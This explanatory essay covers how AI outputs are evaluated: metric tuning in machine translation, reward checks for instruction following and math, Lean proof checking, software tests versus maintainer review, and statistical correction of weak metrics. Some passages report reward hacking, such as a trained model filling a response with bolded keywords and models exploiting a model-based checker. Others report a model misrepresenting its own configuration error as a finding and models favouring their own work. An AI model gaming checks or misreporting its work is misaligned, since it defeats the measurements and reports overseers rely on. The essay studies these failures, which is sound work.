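Developers now often tune translation systems on learned metrics, either by using the metric as a reward or by using it to choose among candidate translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that this can inflate a system's scores, and reports that some entrants had used GEMBA, one of the ranking's model judges, as a reward.

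Lavie and colleagues tested how much this tuning affected the metrics' agreement with human raters. They recalculated soft pairwise accuracy using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
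| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

COMET-22's agreement rose by 0.060, while BLEU's hardly changed. This eliminated the lead of about 0.06 that BLEU had held over COMET-22 among all systems. Tuning may therefore explain much of the learned metrics' poor system-level results that year.

The organizers attribute BLEU's stability to the fact that developers today are unlikely to tune on metrics based on string matching. BLEU would probably lose that stability if developers began tuning on it again. GPT-4.1 was about as stable as BLEU, although it is a model judge.

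The 0.060 is a rough estimate of the effect of tuning, because removing systems also changed the set of comparisons. The agreement of Command R7B, a small model judge, fell by 0.090, which tuning on metrics does not obviously explain. Still, the metrics that gained most were mainly variants of COMET and similar learned metrics, as expected if developers had been tuning on them. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training, and this advice applies equally to BLEU.

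### Training on instructions that a program can check

Developers also use the rule-based checks in IFEval and similar tests as rewards. Unlike BLEU, these checks measure their narrow target almost perfectly, but an answer can follow every checkable instruction and still be useless.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* because many models had become too specialized in IFEval's 25 types of instruction. IFBench has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The researchers also trained models on checkable instructions of types not in IFBench. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model judge to compare answers to ordinary requests.

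| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards from checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards from checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks taught the model a skill that carried over to new types of instruction but made its answers to ordinary requests worse. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the training had not caused a general loss of ability.

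One prompt from the paper shows how a response can get full marks without answering the question. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model did not attempt the problem and filled its response with the keywords, repeated over and over in bold.

To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. An answer that passed a check earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but reduced the gain on IFBench from 19.1 points to about 4.5. It also made the training depend on a model's preferences again.

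Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in five newer set-ups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the checks raised the average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. They also compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, with one model in each pair from before reinforcement learning that included checkable instructions and one from after. In all three pairs, the later model followed more instructions but gave worse answers.

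Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a strange requirement can make a good answer impossible, and a judge who considers only the original request will mark the answer down. But this doesn't explain the whole drop. Quality still fell by 1.26 points among responses that passed the check both before and after training, so the same requirements could be met without that loss.

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, CALIF, that uses the probability the model before training assigns to the new response when the prompt contains only the request. A response such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be very improbable. Simply rewarding higher probability failed, because predictable, repetitive text is also probable. In one test, this more than tripled the average response length and lowered quality from 3.98 to 1.91.

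CALIF therefore gives a bonus only within a range. The lower limit is the probability of the earlier model's response to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the probability of its response to the request alone. A new response whose probability exceeds the upper limit gets no reward. Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised the IFBench score to 34.64 without lowering quality, which stayed at 4.59. The gain was less than half that from training on the checks alone. The checks did not measure the quality of the answer, and CALIF added a rough substitute for that measure, again by using a model.

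The omission also affects published rankings. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only with IFBench's checks. A model could rise in the company's ranking by answering requests less well.

### Rule-based checkers as rewards in mathematics

In mathematics, a rule-based checker is much closer to measuring what the developer wants, at least if the goal is a correct final answer. Such checkers reject many correct answers but seldom accept wrong ones, so a model in training has little to exploit.

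*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with different checkers to see how much this matters. In a hybrid checker, a small language model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests at the best point of each run.

| Checker used for the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
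| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Hybrid with a general-purpose model | 57.3 |
| Hybrid with a model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 |

The rules alone produced most of the improvement. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade answers throughout training, and its grades stayed close to the rule-based rewards, so they found no sign of reward hacking. The hybrid with a general-purpose model added 2.3 points and took about a quarter longer to train. This comparison uses the best point of one run per checker, so the exact difference is uncertain.

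A model in training may learn to exploit a model-based checker by producing wrong answers that the checker accepts. This happened with the fine-tuned checker, even though it had been more accurate than its general-purpose version on ordinary answers. As with BLEU and ROUGE, accuracy on ordinary outputs did not predict how reliable the checker would be as a reward.

False negatives cause a different problem, because correct answers go unrewarded. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time and writes eight answers to it. With a perfect checker, the chance that none of the eight earns a reward is 0.8^8, or 17%. If the checker accepts only 47% of correct answers, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to 45%. When all eight answers get the same reward, the algorithm can't tell better answers from worse ones, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

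Huang and colleagues measured the 47% recall for a rule-based checker on general science questions, where the hybrid's advantage over the rules grew to 3.6 points. They recommend rules alone where both precision and recall are high, and a hybrid where the rules miss too many correct answers. They prefer that the hybrid use a model that outputs only a verdict, without written reasoning. Such a checker resisted exploitation in their tests, including a full training run.

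## Tasks in which a fixed check does measure what is wanted

Rule-based rewards worked in mathematics because the developers wanted correct final answers and the checker tested for little else. A fixed check is valid when a program can decide whether an output has the property the evaluator cares about, the stored answer or specification is right, and every acceptable output passes.

The check is valid if the program passes all the outputs that deserve to pass and no others. If the stored answer is wrong, the program accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one, causing both false positives and false negatives.

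P depends only on the program, while A depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator wants to know whether a piece of code sorts a list, A contains all code that does. If the evaluator wants to know whether a company should adopt the code, A is smaller, because some code that sorts correctly is unreadable or insecure.

### Problems with a single answer

If a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a program can check a response by multiplying its two numbers. It will accept 83 and 97 in either order, and it doesn't need a stored answer, which could be wrong. Similarly, a program can check a Sudoku solution by testing the rows, columns and boxes. If the puzzle accidentally has two solutions, the program will accept both, whereas comparing the response with a stored grid would reject one of them.

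Many numerical problems have to be checked against a stored answer, and a fixed answer format makes this easier. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that developers often use to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This avoids most of the problems that general-purpose checkers have with notation.

The format also determines how much a correct answer shows. If a model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among m possible answers on the rest, its expected score is:

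score = k + (1 − k) / m

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% if each question had four options, and one in seven of its correct answers would be a guess. With 1,000 possible answers, it would score 60.04%, and fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers would be a guess. Real guesses are usually better than random, so these figures are minimums.

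Errors in the answer key matter most when models are very good. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, while a model that has memorized the key scores 100%. Outsiders can't always tell how good a benchmark's questions and answers are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research organization Epoch AI reviewed eight AI benchmarks. Epoch AI verified one, judged three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

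A solver can reach the right answer by a wrong method, like the student who crossed out the sixes in 16/64. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions into which a circle can be divided by straight lines joining every pair of five points on its edge. With one, two, three and four points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A solver who assumes the number always doubles will answer 16, which is correct.

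Chords joining six points on a circle divide it into at most 31 regions, so a solver who doubles the 16 regions for five points will answer 32 and be marked wrong. Test designers can therefore measure some reasoning indirectly by choosing questions on which common wrong methods give wrong answers. This works only for the mistakes they anticipate. If they want to know whether each step is justified, someone or something has to check the steps.

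### Formal proof: checking every step

In mathematics, proof checkers are fixed checks that measure what is wanted. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs usually have too many steps to check by hand, so in Lean, a widely used language for writing them, a small program called the kernel checks them.

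A proof assistant's kernel accepts any valid derivation of the stated theorem, however unusual, without comparing it to a reference proof. A BLEU score would penalize a valid proof for differing from the reference.

However, the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to decide whether that statement expresses what mathematicians mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem. By the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

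That mistake would soon become obvious, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, so the statement would be vacuously true. The kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

Formal code can also prove a different theorem from the one advertised. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by its models, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily think that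 Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges, and it has a standard extension to other complex numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but other mathematicians had confirmed that it was correct by the following afternoon.

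According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That statement was part of the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which also reports a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers. Proving known theorems from the same definitions is a useful test of those definitions, because a badly wrong one would probably make some of the proofs fail.

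The volunteers then had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a similar one. They wrote a separate file that contained the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared the hypothesis in that file with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found an exact match. People therefore had to understand only the statement and its definitions, and could leave checking the 17 million lines to computers.

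Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the desired result as an assumption. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition there.

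Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model helped write the proof. This would be a serious conflict of interest if a model were judging the proof, but the agent started the checking programs and did not determine their results. It could still have misreported those results, but dozens of other people compiled the code themselves and got the same file of raw proof steps.

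The kernel could also have a bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026. Some feared that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

Using several checkers reduces the risk. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a million. But a flaw in Lean's underlying logic would affect every program that implemented the logic faithfully, so the errors might not be independent. Breitner therefore wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, assuming standard set theory. According to the Lean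 and Mathlib communities, con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own kernel, several programs by other developers and a second verified checker.

This case meets the conditions for a valid check unusually well, partly because the Riemann hypothesis is short and its definitions were already in a trusted library. Other statements need much more new code. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of a theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated of these definitions.

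The same post argues that the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that it has a proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. This argument is reasonable for random mistakes but less reassuring about mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. Someone still has to read the definitions to rule those out.

A proof checker can also reject good work for reasons that are not evidence against the theorem. A correct argument in ordinary mathematical prose fails because the kernel reads only formal code. A computer may also have too little memory to check a formal proof. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

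Correctness is also only one of the things mathematicians want from a proof, and a checker accepts a correct proof whether it is elegant or incomprehensible. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Such tests largely replaced text overlap as a way to grade models' code, and a small example shows why. Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a whole number x is even.

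| Code | BLEU, unsmoothed | Result for x = 3 | Result for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return x % 2 == 0` (reference) | 1 | False | True |
| `return x % 2 == 1` | 0.760 | True | False |
| `return not x & 1` | 0 | False | True |

The second line is wrong for every number, but it differs from the reference in only one of six symbols. The third line is correct but shares only two single symbols with the reference. BLEU ranks the second line higher, although two simple tests rank the lines correctly.

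Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found the same problem with real outputs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, and for some of the problems they compared the BLEU scores of their model's working and broken solutions. The scores overlapped heavily, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones. Models were far weaker then than they are now, but the finding does not depend on the model's ability because it concerns the BLEU formula.

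Passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct, because tests cover a limited number of inputs. The line `return x == 4` passes both tests in the table but is wrong for 6. Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring a particular error message that the instructions didn't specify. More and better tests reduce both problems. But even perfect tests of behaviour can't establish that a project should adopt the code, because the people who maintain the project also care whether they can understand and extend the code.

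METR, a research organization that studies the abilities of AI systems, has compared these two standards twice. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of it ready to add to the project. Common problems included missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. The reviewers estimated that even the code that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average.

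The sample was small. A pass rate of 38% on 18 tasks is about seven successes. If none of those seven is ready to merge, the true share of successes that are ready to merge could still be as high as a third.

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software problems that developers had screened for unfair tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions.

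The adjustment is important because maintainers don't always agree with past decisions. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34%, for example, would count as half. Without this step, disagreements that also affect human work would have counted against the agents.

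On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR also found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than the score, but called this result only suggestive.

Neither study shows that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a solution after a maintainer objects. Better instructions might also have prevented some rejections. The agents are now at least a year old, so the rejection rate may be lower for current ones. However, the tests still don't check readability or fit with the rest of the project. The maintainers also rejected some solutions because the code did not work properly, so the tests of behaviour were incomplete too.

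### Equal on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Overall rankings of AI models often include benchmarks with fixed checks. If these benchmarks leave out part of what people want from a model, two models with similar results could still differ in the quality of their work. Epoch AI has published both benchmark results and evidence about the quality of work for the same models.

Its benchmark ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles the statistics that testing agencies use to compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI, the calculation estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, from this formula:

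expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and about 35 on WeirdML.

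Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. For every other model, it reports a 90% credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true position. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, models at 164 and 166 should score about 98.0% and 98.7%, so easy benchmarks contribute little to comparisons of the best models.

The calculation uses only benchmark scores, so no model's opinion enters it unless an individual benchmark uses a model judge. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's general ability, which can conceal differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on an index restricted to software engineering.

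Epoch gave models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the output satisfies. Epoch could hand over a task only if the output scored 100%, so an output that scores 65% still fails. The missing items may also be the hardest. In one experiment from the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models under test.

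*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

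The 17-point gap shows that two models with nearly the same index score can perform quite differently on a particular organization's work. It can't show which of the 41 benchmarks failed to predict this, or whether fixed scoring was responsible. The benchmarks also contain different tasks from Epoch's, which alone could explain the gap.

The size of the gap is uncertain too, because the October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. With that few tasks, if the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The two measures also sometimes agree. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart in Lee's comparison and tied at 65% in October's hand grading.

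The choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch had begun to automate that step. The averages therefore describe work that models could not yet do reliably, and understate how much of Epoch's total work a model could take over.

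## Estimating quality from a weak metric and a small human sample

Epoch AI's hand grading measured what the organization wanted to know, but it covered only 11 tasks, so the averages were imprecise. Human evaluation often has this problem. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question-answering system whose answers people find acceptable 73.3% of the time. With 100 human verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%. Scoring 5,000 answers automatically would give a much narrower interval, but it would be centered on the wrong value if the scorer has a systematic error. An evaluator can use the human verdicts to correct the automatic scores.

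### Correcting the average

Suppose a company has 10,000 translations and wants to know the average rating, from 0 to 100, that people would give them. It scores all of them with chrF and has people rate a random 200.

| | Average chrF | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 translations | 58 | unknown |
| Random sample of 200 | 60 | 74 |

In the sample, the human ratings are 14 points higher than chrF on average. The company adds this difference to the overall chrF average:

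estimate = average metric score of all outputs + average of (human − metric) in the sample
estimate = 58 + 14 = 72

The ratings alone would have given 74. The estimate is lower because the sample scored two points higher on chrF than the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better translations.

A constant error in the metric doesn't change the estimate. If chrF gave every translation 20 points more, the estimate would be 78 + (74 − 80), which is still 72. Errors that vary between translations can make a single estimate too high or too low, but they don't bias it, because the average difference between human and metric scores in a random sample equals, over many samples, the average difference in the full set.

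Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

The method requires a random sample of the outputs that the conclusion is about. Developers must not have tuned the metric on the same ratings, or the differences between the metric's scores and the ratings would look smaller than they are. The overall score must be an average of scores for single outputs, so the method requires the sentence-level version of BLEU.

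The simple formula also requires chrF and the human scores to be on comparable scales. If the software reported chrF as 0.58 and 0.60, the estimate would be 0.58 + 73.40, or 73.98. It would still be unbiased, but chrF would have almost no influence on it.

### How correlation becomes labour saved

A poor metric can make the simple estimate less precise than the ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the metric a weight, λ:

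estimate = average human rating in the sample + λ × (average metric score of all outputs − average metric score in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the simple formula. With λ = 0, it ignores the metric. If the number of outputs, N, is much larger than the number of ratings, n, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

variance = (σ_Y² + λ²σ_F² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F) / n

σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the human ratings and the metric scores, and ρ is the correlation between them on individual outputs. Suppose σ_Y is 20, σ_F is 15 and ρ is 0.3. Without the metric, the variance is 400/n. With λ = 1, it rises to 445/n, so the company would need 11% more ratings to get the same precision as without chrF.

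The best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, here 0.4, which lowers the variance to 364/n and changes the company's estimate from 72 to 73.2. This weight also converts between scales, and it is negative for a metric on which lower scores are better. Substituting it into the formula gives:

variance = σ_Y² × (1 − ρ²) / n

The metric therefore saves a share ρ² of the human ratings without any loss of precision.

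| Correlation ρ | Share of ratings saved | Ratings needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 640 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

The saving is smaller when there are few unrated outputs. It is half of ρ² when there are as many unrated outputs as rated ones, and if people rate every output, the metric adds nothing.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) describes 1 − ρ² as a fundamental limit. If human ratings rise in a straight line with metric scores, no other estimator that is unbiased in large samples can do better with the same data. If the relationship is curved, fitting a curve can do somewhat better.

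Chen and colleagues' formulas for yes-or-no verdicts also show how many human verdicts a rule-based checker can save. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct and the checker never accepts a wrong one. If it accepts 90% of the correct answers, the measured accuracy is 63%, and the checker reduces the number of human verdicts needed by 73%. If it accepts only 47% of them, as one checker did on general science questions, the measured accuracy is 33% and the reduction is 21%. A random sample of human verdicts corrects the underestimate in both cases.

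The correlation also has to hold among the outputs whose average quality the evaluator wants to estimate. BLEU's correlation of 0.70 with grades for German law exams would reduce the number of human grades needed by 49%. If the solutions varied half as much in quality, the correlation would be about 0.44 and the reduction only 19%.

### Small savings in 2018

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tried a version of this method on news summaries and answers to questions. They collected 10,000 judgments from crowdworkers and combined them with BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics. The metrics reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%.

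The metrics correlated only weakly with human judgments. Crowdworkers judged 94% of answers correct when ROUGE-L was above 0.5, but also 71% of those below it, so a low score was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Bad reference answers also caused some of the errors. For a question about how far into a pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move, the reference was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, and two systems that gave the same answer got a perfect ROUGE-L score. Human verdicts on a random sample also correct for bad references, since people mark these answers wrong.

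Disagreement between raters also limited the savings. Chaganty and colleagues define γ as the variance caused by disagreement between raters, divided by the variance in the outputs' true average ratings. If ρ_true is the metric's correlation with those true averages, their result implies:

share of ratings saved = ρ_true² / (1 + γ)

Even a perfect metric can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a fraction 1/(1 + γ), which is the reliability of a single rating. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so a metric could at most halve the number of ratings.

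Counting the edits crowdworkers made when correcting the summaries reduced γ to 0.36 and raised the limit to 74%. However, this cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings. At those prices, counting edits would cost less than ratings for the same relative precision only if the metric were almost perfect.

### Which metrics save the most work in translation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) applied the method to comparisons between translation systems. Its estimator uses the difference between two systems' human ratings for the same passage and the difference between their metric scores. The saving is the squared correlation between these differences, and the paper averages this saving over all pairs of systems.

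They calculated this for six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems, 25 to 35 metrics and between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts. The table shows the share of human ratings each metric would save. GEMBA is a model judge, and the two versions in the table were available only for the later datasets.

| Dataset | BLEU | chrF | GEMBA | Best learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 1.3% | 2.7% | – | 15.5% |
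| English–Russian, 2022 | 1.4% | 2.0% | – | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 0.5% | 1.0% | – | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 4.3% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 12.4% |

In a project that needs 1,000 ratings, BLEU would save between 3 and 43 of them, and the best learned metric would save between 93 and 186. chrF did better than BLEU on every dataset and beat GEMBA on one. These savings are theoretical, but Gao and colleagues also measured each metric's savings by repeatedly drawing samples from the data. The measured savings correlated with the theoretical ones at 0.86 to 0.99.

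The savings are low partly because the study compared systems on the same passages, so detecting that a passage was hard for both systems did not help. The metrics' correlations averaged 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems and 0.27 to 0.43 for the ratings themselves. Using the same passages is still better, because using different passages for each system would have made the variance of the combined estimate 11% to 167% higher, depending on the dataset.

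Metrics rank differently by how much work they save than by how well they order systems. For Japanese to English, GEMBA came third of 35 on soft pairwise accuracy but 16th on savings, while COMET came 14th and second. GEMBA would be the better choice for someone with no human ratings, and COMET for someone who can collect some.

A consistent error in favour of one system can ruin a metric's ranking, but the human sample corrects it. The number of human ratings saved depends on how well the metric predicts the passages on which one system beats the other by more. The direction of the prediction doesn't matter, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A metric called REUSE ranked the English–German systems largely backwards, with a correlation of −0.65, and would still save 0.8% of the ratings.

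Correcting a metric with human ratings weakens the case for choosing a fixed formula to avoid a model's bias. If a model judge gives its own translations five extra points, those points raise its average over all passages and its average over the sample equally, so the correction cancels them out. Gao and colleagues tested the correction with GEMBA. GEMBA's scores alone produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the figure was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from the ratings alone.

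Newer model judges may save much more. The best one in the WMT26 results had a correlation of 0.736 with differences in human scores between translations of the same passage, compared with 0.601 for chrF. Squaring these correlations gives estimated savings of 54% and 36%. The real savings are probably lower, because the correlations pool all pairs of systems and so also reflect large differences in quality between systems. On the English–Chinese data from 2023, the best metric's pooled correlation of 0.600 suggests a saving of 36%, but the metric would save only 18.6%.

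Very small samples cause another problem, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same ratings. In simulations with 20 ratings and no real difference between two systems, the standard test wrongly showed one system to be better in 7–12% of trials, rather than the nominal 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences and recalculates the result each time, had a false positive rate close to 5%, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

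### What the correction cannot repair

The method estimates the average rating that people would give, whatever those people are rating. If the company's raters see only the English text, they may give a high score to a fluent translation that has lost the word "not". More ratings and a better metric would then estimate fluency more precisely, which is not what the company needs to know about a medical leaflet. The two panels whose average scores for the same news summaries barely correlated would lead to different "unbiased" estimates. Chaganty and colleagues similarly note that changing the raters' instructions changes the quantity that the method estimates.

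A sample from the wrong population also produces a wrong correction. Suppose the company's raters scored only news articles, where ratings are 14 points above chrF, but the company wants to know about contracts, where ratings are 4 points above it. The estimate for contracts would be 10 points too high, and rating more news articles would not help. A similar error occurs if raters may skip passages they find difficult, or if the company keeps using an old correction after training its system on chrF. In the last case, a new random sample of ratings would fix the problem by showing how chrF relates to quality in the new outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues have versions of the method that handle some differences between the sample and the target population, but the evaluator has to know which kind of difference is present.

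Correcting the average also doesn't correct the scores of individual outputs. In the drug example, chrF gives 86.5 to the translation that reverses the meaning and 30.6 to the one that preserves it. Adding the company's 14 points would raise these to 100.5 and 44.6, so the dangerous translation would still score higher, and its score would exceed the maximum of 100. Fitting a curve to the ratings wouldn't change the order either, as long as higher chrF scores go with higher ratings on average.
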